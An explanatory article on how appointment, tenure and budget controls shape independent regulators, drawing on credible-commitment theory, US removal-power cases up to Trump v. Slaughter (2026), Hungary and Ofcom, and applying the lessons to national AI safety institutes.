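# Appointment, tenure and budget controls over independent regulators, and what they mean for national AI safety institutes

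## What is an independent regulator, and why do governments create one?

An independent regulator is a public body that makes or enforces rules in a particular field, such as energy or financial markets, and that the law at least partly shields from day-to-day direction by ministers or a president. A survey of network industries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found that 87% of energy regulators in its member countries were independent, as were 84% in electronic communications, 83% in rail and 76% in water, but only half in air transport. A government can weaken such a body without changing its founding law by choosing its leaders, ending their terms early or cutting its budget. Governments can use the same three controls over the AI safety institutes that several of them have set up since 2023, although most of those institutes do not regulate anyone.

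Legal power separates a regulator from other expert bodies. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) defines a regulator as an entity that statute authorises to impose obligations or burdens, through functions such as licensing, approvals, inspection and enforcement. An advisory body has no such power, so a minister or firm may ignore its opinions. A ministry has the power but works directly under a politician. Giandomenico Majone's *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998) places the independent agency outside that line of command, and notes that it combines expertise with writing rules or judging cases, a mixture that many people think improper in a ministry. Courts are at least as independent of politicians, but they settle the disputes that parties bring to them, while a regulator can usually write general rules and watch over one sector continuously. Agencies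 do not always fit these distinctions neatly. For example, the French competition authority that Majone described could not open its own investigations, because the government had kept that power.

### A promise that is hard to break

Majone's main explanation for why governments give this power away is credible commitment. People trust a promise more if the government cannot easily break it. The idea comes from economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government that always picks the best policy for the moment can get worse results than one that follows a fixed rule, even if it is well informed and means well, because people act on what they expect the government to do later. Suppose a government would rather have no houses on a flood plain, but would build dams if houses stood there. People can foresee the dams, so they build the houses. Patents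 address the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but an inventor who expected that would not have spent money developing it.

Their two-period model locates the loss exactly. Private actors make choices x₁ and x₂, the government sets policies π₁ and π₂, and S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂) measures social welfare. By the second period x₁ is history, so the government chooses π₂ by its direct effect on S and its effect through x₂. But x₁ depended on what people expected π₂ to be. A plan that is best from the start has to count one more term when it sets π₂:

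(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

Here X₁ and X₂ are the functions that describe how people's choices respond. The term multiplies the effect of the expected policy on early choices by the value of those choices to society. A government that waits until the second period to decide leaves this term out, which is harmless only if the term is zero.

In an invented example, a company can build a power station for 100 million, all spent before it sells any electricity. A price rule lets it earn 130 million over the station's life, after running costs. Customers value the electricity at 160 million after running costs, so they gain 30 million. An election falls just after construction ends, and the new government could cut the price until the company earns only 60 million. The company would keep the station running, since it cannot move it and 60 million is better than nothing.

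| Outcome (millions) | Company | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Station built, price rule survives | +30 | +30 |
| Station built, price cut after the election | −40 | +100 |
| Station not built | 0 | 0 |

Once the station is built, a government that cares mostly about customers does best by cutting the price, and the company can foresee this. If p is the chance that the price rule survives, the company expects to earn 130p + 60(1 − p) million, which exceeds 100 million only when p is above 4/7, or about 57%. At even odds it expects 95 million and doesn't build, so the customers lose their 30 million too. If an independent regulator controls the price rule and the company therefore puts p at 90%, it expects 123 million and builds. The government could instead offer a better price, but at even odds it would have to promise 140 million, so customers would pay 10 million more because the company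 doubts the promise. The higher price might also give the next government more reason to cut it.

The regulator can therefore be open to some political control, as long as it raises p above 57%. But if the incoming government can replace the regulator's head in its first week, p falls back towards the odds of the election, whatever the statute's provisions on independence.

Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change, for instance by having Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. Majone extended the argument to agencies. He argued that a legislature cannot bind its successor, and that politicians who expect to lose office have little reason to invest in policies that pay off after the next election. He concluded that an agency one step removed from elections can keep policy more consistent. He points to American utilities, which cities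 regulated throughout the nineteenth century. Between 1907 and 1922 nearly thirty states created utility commissions, and some economic historians think they did so to stop cities from imposing burdens that would scare off investment.

The argument has limits even in the industries it was developed for. According to the OECD's review of the literature, an independent regulator protects against a price squeeze but not against outright seizure of the asset. Independence also matters less where firms invest repeatedly, because a government that will need their investment next year already has a reason to keep its promises.

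Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, tested the credible-commitment explanation statistically. He scored the legal independence of 33 regulators in seven European countries, covering electricity, telecommunications, financial markets, food safety and pharmaceuticals. Economic regulators were markedly more independent than social regulators, such as those protecting health. Countries with more veto players (parties whose consent a change of policy needs) gave their regulators less independence, which fits the theory, since policy there is already hard to reverse. Openness to the world economy, which Majone had expected to matter, made no difference. The best statistical model explained a little under half of the variation, and European Union law that calls for independent regulators in some economic sectors may account for part of the pattern.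 Testing AI models for danger is closer to food safety than to electricity pricing, so the commitment motive gives governments a weaker reason to make the testers independent.

### Expertise, and distance from two sides

Expertise is the older reason for delegating to a regulator. A regulated firm knows its own costs, and how hard it is trying to reduce them, better than any official. A body that hires specialists on merit and keeps them through changes of government can narrow that gap, though the OECD says sector regulators seldom have the capacity or the up-to-date information to close it. Majone doubts that expertise alone explains much, since politicians write very detailed tax law and ministries can hire consultants. He also discusses the theory that legislators delegate to shift the blame for hard decisions. If so, a government has a reason to create a regulator but very little reason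 to protect it afterwards.

Governments also create independent regulators to distance regulation from politicians and regulated firms. Where the state owns the dominant company, a rival may refuse to enter the market if the state also writes the rules. Ministers have local interests as well. Majone recounts that the first head of the National Rivers Authority, then the water-pollution regulator for England and Wales, resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed him to be lenient with a textile firm near the minister's constituency. Firms also put pressure on regulators, and economists call it capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A regulator with its own secure funding and staff is, in principle, harder to capture than a ministry.

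### The case against insulation

Voters cannot remove an insulated regulator. If an energy board sets prices that most people consider unfair, they can vote out the government, but the same board can remain in place. Majone, who favours delegation, accepts this drawback, noting that elected politicians can transfer their powers to an agency but not their legitimacy. He quotes the American critic Marver Bernstein, who warned in 1955 that independent commissions would substitute "the voice of the expert for the voice of the people". Stefan Voigt's *Non-Majoritarian Institutions* reports a newer criticism from political scientists, that such bodies strengthen populists and so contribute to democratic decline. In the United States, the objection takes the form of a constitutional dispute over the president's power to dismiss officials.

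The objection is strongest against the commitment argument. Kydland and Prescott showed that governments go wrong even with an agreed and fixed measure of social welfare, but elections exist largely because people do not agree on one. In the power-station example, the price cut moves 70 million from the company to its customers. If voters chose the new government to get that transfer, it is hard to call the result a policy failure. Gilardi writes that a promise can be broken because a government adapts to new circumstances or because a new government wants something different. Insulating a regulator from politicians blocks both kinds of change. Whether that is justified depends a good deal on which kind one expects to be more common and how much weight one gives to the people who were promised something.

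Independence from politicians does not by itself make a regulator independent of the firms it oversees, and it may make capture by those firms harder to correct. A regulator deals with its firms constantly, depends on them for information and often recruits from them. Over half of the regulators in an OECD survey placed no restrictions on the jobs that professional staff take before or after their service. If a board comes to favour the industry, the clause meant to protect it from a bullying minister also protects it from a minister who wants to fix the problem.

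Majone replies that agencies can be held accountable by means other than elections. Parliament can define an agency's aims narrowly and require it to give reasons and hold hearings, and courts can review its decisions. Politicians may also keep a power to overrule the agency, provided that using it is neither too easy nor too difficult. He offers German merger control as a model. The economics minister can authorise a merger that the Federal Cartel Office has refused, but must first obtain the opinion of a separate expert commission, and ministers have rarely been willing to accept the political consequences. The European Central Bank seemed to him too hard to overrule, because member states can change its status only by a unanimous treaty amendment. Majone's reply is a good one, but it describes what a careful legislature would do. He himself found that Britain, which then had the most extensive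 system of economic regulation in Europe, had little structured parliamentary supervision and weak review by the courts.

### Three levers, and two kinds of independence

Majone lists the appointment of key personnel and control of the budget among the tools elected politicians use to hold an agency accountable. A government that wants to pressure an agency uses the same tools. Tenure, meaning the conditions on which leaders stay in office, is a third.

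Appointment determines who leads a regulator. The OECD considers nomination more critical than the formal appointment because hearings and votes are public, while the choice of nominee is often a "black box". Many boards have *staggered terms*, which end in different years so that no government fills every seat at once. Most also have a *quorum*, the minimum number of members who must be in office or present for the board to act, so vacancies can matter as much as poor appointments. In American law, an *inferior officer* is an official who has limited authority and is supervised by a more senior appointee.

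Tenure rules determine how long a regulator's leaders stay in office. A *fixed term* is a set number of years in office, and it protects the official only if the law also limits early dismissal. *For-cause protection* allows the government to dismiss the official only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. Under *at-will removal*, the government may dismiss the official at any time without giving a reason.

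The budget limits what a regulator's leaders can do in office. An *appropriation* is money that a legislature votes for a body, usually one year at a time, and the OECD finds that annual votes make a regulator easier to influence than multi-year ones. It considers the source of the money, whether taxes or fees on industry, less important than how the amounts are set and released. In the United States, *apportionment* is the step at which the White House budget office releases appropriated money to an agency in instalments, sometimes with conditions. *Impoundment* occurs when the executive delays spending appropriated money or refuses to spend it.

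Rules on appointment, tenure and budget make up a regulator's *formal independence*, the protection written in law. *Actual independence* is how far the regulator in practice decides without direction from politicians or the firms it oversees. The OECD notes that a regulator inside a ministry may act more independently than one that is a separate legal entity. Researchers have found formal independence much easier to measure than actual independence.

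### Where AI safety institutes fit

An AI safety institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches the risks they pose. Most such institutes have no power to compel anyone. They cannot license a model, block its release or fine its developer, and they generally see a model before release because the developer has agreed to show it. They are therefore not regulators under the OECD's definition, and a body with only consultative powers scores zero for regulatory competence on Gilardi's index. This changes both sides of the argument about insulation. An institute imposes no burdens on anyone, so voters lose less if they cannot remove its head, and investors have no price rule to rely on. But its findings about a model are useful to outsiders only if they believe that neither a minister nor the developer could have softened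 them. Even without legal powers, an institute has a head whom someone appoints and can perhaps dismiss, and a budget that someone can cut.

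## How does control over appointments change what a regulator does?

A regulator keeps its legal powers when its leaders change, but new leaders may use those powers differently. Shortly after taking office in 2001, President George W. Bush appointed three members of the five-seat Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecoms. In 2003 the commission relaxed its limits on owning both newspapers and television stations. *Not-So-Independent Agencies* (Devins and Lewis, 2008), which started from that case, used data on twelve commissions and found that presidents were taking longer to win a majority than they once had, although they could rely on it more when they got it. The data did not support Devins and Lewis's suspicion that commissioners leave so often that a new president can quickly take over an independent commission despite fixed terms.

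### What each step gives the appointing government

An American president fills a commission seat by nominating someone, whom the Senate must then confirm. The president chooses the nominee and usually the timing, since the law rarely sets a deadline. According to Devins and Lewis, Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford looked mainly for subject expertise when they filled regulatory posts, while Ronald Reagan's staff vetted candidates for "ideological consistency and intensity". The head of Reagan's personnel office later wrote that the president had told him to make political and philosophical loyalty a primary consideration. Later presidents continued to vet candidates this way.

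The Senate can reject a president's nominees, which limits the president's control over appointments. A single senator can delay a vote by placing a "hold" on a nominee, and can use the delay to bargain. The average wait between nomination and confirmation has grown noticeably since the mid-1970s. At the end of 2007, the six-seat Federal Election Commission had no member confirmed by the Senate for a regular term, because Democrats objected to one Republican nominee and Republicans refused to advance the others without him. Presidents have sometimes bypassed the Senate by making temporary appointments during its recesses. Reagan made six such appointments to commissions in his first year.

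Some laws also say what experience a nominee must have. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, Congress required the head of the federal disaster agency to have a background in emergency management and at least five years of executive experience. *Congressional Expectations of Presidential Self-Restraint*, which covers this post and several others, concludes that Congress relied on presidents to restrain themselves when it wrote the rules. The president still judges who meets the test, so a vague requirement may exclude only the plainly unqualified. But if the requirement is very specific and demands long experience in an industry, most eligible candidates will have worked for the firms that the regulator oversees.

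More than half of the multimember agencies in the US government have a party-balance rule, which typically limits any one party to a bare majority of the seats. In theory, a president can get round the rule by choosing a sympathiser from the other party. Richard Nixon gave a Democratic seat on the FCC to James Quello, who had donated $1,100 to Nixon's re-election campaign.

Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*, tested whether presidents usually do this. They used campaign donations to estimate the politics of 578 people appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014, on a scale where one unit is a standard deviation among donors. The gap between the average scores of appointees from the president's own party and those from other parties was 0.80 under both Carter and Reagan, 1.62 under Bill Clinton and 1.92 under Barack Obama. From 2000 onwards, Democratic appointees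 held almost the same views whether a Republican or a Democratic president appointed them, and the same was true of Republican appointees.

Feinstein and Hemel did not find that the gap widens when the opposition controls the Senate, as would be expected if opposition senators were forcing presidents to choose genuine opponents. They think the gap is more likely to exist because presidents can no longer find many liberal Republicans or conservative Democrats to appoint. Donations are an imperfect guide to how a person will vote on a board, but Feinstein and Hemel also cite a 2007 study of the FCC by Daniel Ho, who found that a commissioner's party strongly predicted their votes even after he allowed for the appointing president's party.

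A party-balance rule limits how many seats the president's party can hold but doesn't require the president to fill the rest. Feinstein and Hemel warned that a president could skew a board by appointing allies quickly and stalling on everyone else. *Dismantling Independence*, Piper's paper for the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, describes this happening after January 2025. The Senate confirmed 12 new Republican members of boards and commissions and no Democrats, while President Trump dismissed or tried to dismiss 16 Democrats from party-balanced bodies. Nine bodies had no opposition member left. The Senate had for years confirmed nominees in bipartisan pairs, including about 90% of Federal Election Commission members up to 2020, but either side could drop this custom.

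Commissioners can also change their party registration. In 2003 and 2004, two Republicans on the eight-seat US Commission on Civil Rights re-registered as independents. President Bush then appointed two more Republicans. Six members were now Republicans or had recently been, although the law allowed only four from one party. The Justice Department advised that only the members' affiliation at the time of the new appointment mattered. Feinstein and Hemel found repeated attempts to fill other-party seats with friendly independents only at this commission, which investigates and advises but cannot regulate.

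On many US commissions the president can also choose the chair from among the sitting members, without a new Senate vote. George W. Bush put Kevin Martin on the FCC in 2001 and made him its chair in 2005. A chair usually sets the agenda and directs most of the staff, so new presidents may be able to stop a regulator's unfinished work long before their appointees hold a majority. Passing new rules still takes votes, and Feinstein and Hemel note that most multimember agencies can take official action only at or after a formal meeting with a quorum. They also note that commissioners generally hire their own advisers.

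Reappointment gives a government influence over sitting members, since those who want a second term have a reason not to annoy whoever decides on it. A single non-renewable term removes that reason. Many American commissioners can also stay on after their terms end until the Senate confirms a successor. A quarter of those who left during Bush's first term had stayed on, compared with about 15% under Dwight Eisenhower. Staying on helps an opponent of the president keep a seat, but the president can replace them at any time by getting a successor confirmed.

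### How quickly a majority turns

Suppose a board has five seats with five-year terms, and one term ends each June. A new president takes office in January and inherits three opponents and two allies. Replacing one opponent would give the president a majority, so the wait depends on when the first opponent's term ends. The table assumes that members serve until their successors arrive and that nobody resigns.

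| Whose terms end first | Chance, if the order is random | Majority turns if successors are ready at once | Majority turns if each successor takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent's | 60% | Month 5 | Month 11 |
| One ally's, then an opponent's | 30% | Month 17 | Month 23 |
| Both allies', then an opponent's | 10% | Month 29 | Month 35 |
| Average wait | | 11 months | 17 months |

The majority therefore changes within three years in every case, and usually within one or two. Resignations can make this much faster. If an opponent resigns in January, the board is tied at two each, and the president gains a majority as soon as the Senate confirms a replacement, which takes six months in the slower version. If two opponents resign, the president's allies have a two-to-one majority before the Senate has voted on anyone, provided that three members make a quorum. An ally's resignation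 doesn't bring a majority sooner, because appointing a new ally only restores the earlier numbers.

Devins and Lewis measured how long presidents waited to get a majority from their own party on commissions between 1921 and the presidency of George W. Bush. Each of their 90 observations covers one commission during one president's first term. When the White House changed parties, presidents waited 13 to 14 months on average, which falls between the two averages in the table. When the new president belonged to the same party as the old one, the wait was one or two months. Presidents eventually won a majority in every case but one, the nuclear regulator under Carter. Devins and Lewis left the Federal Election Commission out of this calculation because its seats split evenly between the parties.

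But outgoing presidents tend to give the longest-running terms to their own side, so the first terms to end often belong to the new president's allies. Commissions had about twice as many vacancies after a change of party as after a handover within one party (0.76 per commission against 0.39), but the extra vacancies were also in seats that the new president's own party had held. Members of the president's party left 11 months before their terms ended, on average, while members of the opposing party left about four and a half months early. Devins and Lewis think opponents stay because they know that leaving would give the president a seat to fill. Clinton and George W. Bush each waited about 20 months for a party majority.

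Presidents took longer, 26 months on average, to appoint most of the members themselves. In the example, this happens when the third term ends, in month 29. The longer figure matters if commissioners vote with the president who appointed them, and the shorter one if they vote with their party. As American parties have moved apart, party has become the better predictor of how commissioners vote. Devins and Lewis conclude that a president who has won a party majority now has more influence over independent commissions than presidents ever had. However, their figures count seats and do not show how much decisions changed.

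A party-balance rule can speed up a new president's takeover of a commission, because the outgoing president's opponents already hold some of the seats and fewer need replacing. Feinstein and Hemel give the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has five seats, with one term ending each June. If no rule had limited Obama's choices and the Senate had confirmed all his nominees, Donald Trump would have inherited five Democrats in January 2017 and waited until June 2019 for a majority. With a limit of three Democrats, he could have won a majority when the first Democrat's term ended.

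Staggered terms slow a president's replacement of a commission's members only if those members can serve out their terms. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service expects the reasoning to apply to most similar commissions (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). In *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies* (2026), Devins argues that political will has always mattered more than agency design or the Court's doctrine on dismissal. He puts much of the blame on Congress, whose members now defend their parties more readily than their institution.

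### Empty seats and acting heads

If the president in the example dismissed all three opponents on the first day, the two allies would control every vote but lack a quorum of three. The National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between private employers and workers, also needs three members for a quorum. Two of its five seats were already empty in January 2025 when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, a Democrat, leaving two members. A district court ordered her reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while the case continued. According to Piper, the labor board and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, both lacked a quorum for several months and could not decide cases.

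A stalled board favours whichever side benefits from delay. When the Merit Systems Protection Board stalled, the government was making large cuts to the federal workforce, so it benefited from employees having nowhere to take their appeals. This does not prove that the administration wanted to stop the boards working, because it also believed that limits on dismissing their members were unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service notes that senators can also use a quorum rule to keep an agency from acting, by refusing to confirm enough members. It suggests that Congress could add quorum rules to commissions that lack them.

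Vacancies can stop an agency from acting, but they can also leave one official in control of it. In 2007 a vacancy on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, then a three-member board, left it unable to issue new rules. After Trump dismissed the commission's three Democrats in May 2025 and a Republican resigned, acting chairman Peter Feldman was the only member left out of five, and he held full decision-making authority. The commission continued to issue safety standards and settle cases with companies. Piper writes that it also changed its cost-benefit method in a way that lowers the value placed on the loss of children's lives.

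Presidents may also leave posts open on purpose. Kinane (2019), in *Control without Confirmation*, recorded whether each Senate-confirmed post in the fifteen executive departments had a permanent holder, an acting holder or nobody in each year from 1977 to 2015, a total of 10,331 observations. She used budget requests to judge whether a president wanted an agency to grow or shrink, and job descriptions to judge whether a post had much influence over policy. She expected presidents to leave influential posts empty in agencies they wanted to shrink, since an agency without leaders tends to do less. In agencies they wanted to expand, she expected them to install acting officials, who can start work without the Senate's approval.

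The results support her second prediction better than her first. In her model, an influential post had an 8.3% chance of being held by an acting official when the president wanted the agency to grow, against 7.3% when the president wanted it to shrink (p = 0.08). The post had a 6.3% chance of being empty when the president wanted the agency to grow, against 7.3% when the president wanted it to shrink, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). The published article, Kinane (2021), also emphasises acting officials. *How Presidents Use Vacancies and Temporary Appointments to Achieve Policy Priorities*, Ramanathan's summary of that article, reports that presidents did tend to leave posts empty in agencies they wanted to shrink. It adds that they have used acting officials in those agencies more often since a 1998 law let such officials serve for longer.

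The effects on acting officials are small, and a budget request is a rough measure of what a president wants from an agency. Kinane's data cover departments, not commissions. The 1998 law does not let acting officials fill seats on independent boards, so an empty seat stays empty unless the Senate confirms someone or the president makes a recess appointment.

An agency with a single head can run for a long time under an acting head. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend American government networks and critical infrastructure. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security, not an independent regulator, so its position is closer to that of many AI safety institutes than to the FCC's. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* that by November 2026 the agency had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent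 director and was rebuilding after workforce cuts.

The Senate caused part of the delay in appointing a CISA director. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, waited there until he withdrew in April 2026. According to CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA*, one of the holds on him came from Senator Ron Wyden, who wanted CISA to publish a report on the security of telecoms networks. Trump then took about seven months to name a replacement. By that time the acting director, Nick Andersen, was close to the legal limit on his service. CyberScoop notes that a new nomination could pause that limit, so a nomination can extend an acting head's tenure as well as end it.

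An acting head has no fixed term and has not been questioned by senators for the job, which suits a president who wants quick compliance. Trump said in 2019 that he liked acting officials because they gave him "more flexibility". However, *Strategy and Consequences of the “Broken” Appointments Process*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, reports that although presidents use vacancies strategically, agencies without Senate-confirmed leaders respond less to a new administration's goals. A government may therefore need a permanent leader if it wants an agency to do something new, but can manage without one if it mainly wants the agency to do less.

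### Long terms and loyal appointees

A long term protects members from later governments, including members chosen for loyalty. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its small ally won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament. They passed laws creating a five-member Media Council with nine-year terms. Parliament elects its members by a two-thirds vote, which would normally force rival parties to agree on candidates, but the governing parties had enough votes on their own, and their nominees took all five seats.

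Council members serve nine years, longer than two full parliamentary terms. If Fidesz had lost the 2014 election, its appointees could have stayed until 2019, and a new government with an ordinary majority would have needed other parties' votes to elect their successors. Fidesz won again, and in December 2019 parliament elected a second council for another nine years, again entirely from the governing parties' nominees. The council also awards radio frequencies. In 2020 it refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, citing breaches of reporting rules, and the station left the airwaves in February 2021.

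Staggered terms would have limited what one parliament could do. With five nine-year terms spread evenly, a seat would open about every 22 months, and a four-year parliament would usually fill two seats. The first appointments to a new body are harder to protect, because someone must fill every seat at once. Devins and Lewis describe how a US president who expects to lose power can create a commission, fill it with sympathisers and leave their policies in place for years.

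In Britain ministers choose the chair of Ofcom, the communications regulator, under a public code. A panel that includes an independent member interviews the candidates and tells ministers which of them are "appointable". Ministers normally choose from those names, and a Commissioner for Public Appointments oversees the process. A minister who wants someone the panel has rejected must consult the commissioner and justify the choice in public. A parliamentary committee can question the chosen candidate but cannot block the appointment.

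In 2021 Boris Johnson's government favoured Paul Dacre, a former editor of the *Daily Mail*, to chair Ofcom, according to widespread press reports. The panel judged him not appointable. Ministers then decided to rerun the competition, which allowed him to reapply, but he withdrew in November 2021, before a second panel could decide on his candidacy. In 2022 ministers chose Michael Grade, a Conservative member of the House of Lords who had chaired both the BBC and ITV. By then an interim chair had led Ofcom's board for more than a year. The British process delayed ministers and caused them some embarrassment, whereas the two-thirds rule had caused Fidesz no such trouble. But the British process did not stop ministers from rejecting the panel's result, and Dacre's candidacy ended because he withdrew.

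## Can a regulator's leader be dismissed before the term ends?

In the United States, the president can now usually dismiss a regulator's leader before the term ends. For ninety years, Congress had protected the members of dozens of boards and commissions by letting the president dismiss them only for stated reasons, and presidents almost never tested this limit. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, and probably for most bodies like it. On the same day, 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep their protection. European Union law, by contrast, requires member states to limit the early dismissal of some regulators.

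The US Constitution sets out how senior officials are appointed, but its only provision for removing them is impeachment. Courts have therefore developed the law of dismissal case by case, usually after an official contested a dismissal.

### The postmaster and the commissioner

An 1876 law required the Senate's consent before a president could dismiss certain postmasters. Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without that consent, and Myers sued unsuccessfully for his lost pay. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that a president must rely on other people to carry out the laws and so must be free to remove "those for whom he can not continue to be responsible". The 1876 law gave the Senate a veto over dismissals but did not limit the president's reasons for them. Judges have argued ever since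 about whether Taft's reasoning also prevents Congress from listing the permitted reasons.

Nine years later the Court seemed to settle that question in favour of Congress. William Humphrey, a conservative Republican on the FTC, was two years into a seven-year term when Franklin Roosevelt asked him to resign. When Humphrey refused, Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-line letter. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but the letter mentioned none of these. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

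In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC did "quasi-legislative" work when it filled in the details of a broad law for Congress, and "quasi-judicial" work when it helped courts decide on remedies. It concluded that the commission exercised no executive power, so the president's control of the executive branch did not extend to it. The Court also thought that nobody can be relied on to resist the will of a person who can dismiss them at any time. Humphrey's heirs collected his salary, but he never returned to the commission.

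Within weeks of the ruling, the House of Representatives added the same protection to the bill that created the National Labor Relations Board. In 1958 the Court extended the principle to a commission that settled wartime prisoners' compensation claims, although the law creating the commission contained no clause on dismissal.

### Smaller and smaller exceptions

*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) concerned an independent counsel, a prosecutor appointed to investigate senior officials, whom the attorney general could dismiss only for good cause. The Court upheld the limit by seven votes to one. Chief Justice William Rehnquist set aside the labels used in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) and asked whether the limit stopped the president from doing his constitutional job. He thought it did not, because the counsel was an inferior officer with a narrow task and the attorney general could still remove her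 for misconduct. *A President Unbound*, a critical article on the *California Law Review*'s website, stresses that Rehnquist accepted the 1935 warning about the "coercive influence" of a power to dismiss at will. But he conceded in a footnote that even the FTC of 1935 would now count as executive, at least to some degree. *Morrison* thus left the result of *Humphrey's Executor* in place but abandoned its reasoning.

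In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) the Court considered a board that oversees company auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could dismiss the board's members only for cause, and the Court assumed that the president could dismiss the SEC's commissioners only for cause. A president who thought a board member was failing could therefore neither remove that member nor punish the SEC for refusing to. The Court struck down the board members' protection, so the SEC could dismiss them at will, and the board continued to operate. The law on the SEC contains no for-cause clause, as Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in 2026, but officials and judges had long acted as if it did.

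*Seila Law* (2020) concerned the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single director with a five-year term. The Court held that the president must be able to dismiss the director at will. It reasoned that the director had no colleagues to act as a check, that the position had almost no precedent in American history, and that a president serving four years might never get to appoint a director. Chief Justice John Roberts described unrestricted removal as the general rule and recognised two exceptions, one for inferior officers with limited duties and one for expert commissions like the FTC as it existed in 1935. He suggested that Congress could fix the problem by turning the bureau into a commission.

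In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court applied the same rule to the single director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the large government-backed mortgage companies. It held that the rule does not depend on how much power an agency has. It also held that shareholders who wanted to undo the agency's past decisions had to show that the director's unlawful protection from dismissal had harmed them. By then, only the leaders of multimember commissions were firmly protected, and their protection rested on a 1935 judgment whose reasoning the Court no longer accepted.

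### Dismissal first, judgment later

President Trump began dismissing commission members in early 2025 without citing any of the listed causes. The Congressional Research Service counts dozens of such dismissals, and members of at least eight agencies sued. The administration argued that the limits were unconstitutional and that it could ignore them. Lower courts thought that *Humphrey's Executor* still bound them and ordered that several members be reinstated.

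The Supreme Court suspended those orders while the cases continued. In May 2025 it kept Gwynne Wilcox off the labor board because it thought the government would probably show that the board exercised "considerable executive power". It also thought that letting a dismissed official keep using that power would harm the government more than temporary removal would harm the official. In July it suspended the reinstatement of three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission and told lower courts to take its interim orders into account in similar cases.

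Rebecca Slaughter's case was harder for the government because she sat on the Federal Trade Commission, whose members *Humphrey's Executor* had protected from dismissal without cause. Trump had nominated her in 2018. In March 2025 he dismissed her and Alvaro Bedoya, the other remaining Democrat, telling them their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". A district court ordered her reinstatement in July. In September an appeals court refused to suspend that order while the government appealed, saying the appeal had no prospect of success. On 22 September, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended the reinstatement and took the case for full argument. Justice Elena Kagan wrote a dissent.

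Fifteen months passed between Slaughter's dismissal and the final judgment, and court orders returned her to office for only a few days at a time. The for-cause clause and the precedent upholding it remained in force throughout. Such a clause therefore protects a regulator's decisions only if a court will keep the official in office during the lawsuit. Back pay, which is all that Humphrey's heirs won, compensates the official, but the government keeps the vacancy it created.

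### The argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*

Roberts, writing for six justices, argues that the Constitution gives all executive power to one person, and that this power includes dismissing subordinates at will. He then argues that the first Congress understood it this way, that later cases support this, and that the FTC exercises executive power. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agrees that there is one president but disputes nearly everything Roberts infers from that.

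Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in a president. Roberts recounts that most American states in 1787 had weak governors who needed a council's consent, and that the Constitution's drafters chose a single head so that voters would know whom to blame. Sotomayor replies that this does not settle what that power includes. Parliament often restricted the English Crown's power to dismiss its own officers, and states with similar clauses also limited their governors. She finds it unlikely that people who had just fought a king gave their president a power the king had lacked.

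Roberts infers the power to dismiss from the president's responsibility. If a deputy can use the president's authority against his wishes, the president no longer controls it and cannot fairly be held responsible for it. Roberts also cites an old rule that whoever appoints an officer may remove him. Sotomayor argues that this rule would require the Senate's consent for removal too, since a president needs that consent to appoint senior officers. Alexander Hamilton said the same while campaigning for the Constitution, writing in *The Federalist* No. 77 that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint". Roberts answers that "displace" may have meant "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton had described removal as part of the executive power.

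The longest exchange concerns the first Congress, which created the first departments in 1789. Under a House draft, the head of foreign affairs would "be removable by the President". James Madison's allies got this wording deleted because it might suggest that Congress was granting the power. The final law instead specified who would keep the department's papers whenever the president removed its head. Roberts reads this as a decision that the power comes from the Constitution, and he argues that Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit pardons. According to Sotomayor, the House was debating whether the Senate had to consent to dismissals, and nobody voted on whether Congress could restrict the reasons for them.

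Both opinions cite the legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash. Roberts quotes a 2023 article by Prakash and Aditya Bamzai, which concludes that the 1789 laws implicitly endorsed a constitutional power of removal. Sotomayor quotes an earlier article by Prakash, which found that Congress had not endorsed the further view that it had no authority to modify that power. The two findings are compatible, and together they favour Sotomayor's account of the vote. They don't settle the case, because Madison argued in the debate that Congress had "no right to diminish or modify" an executive power, and several early presidents held similar views.

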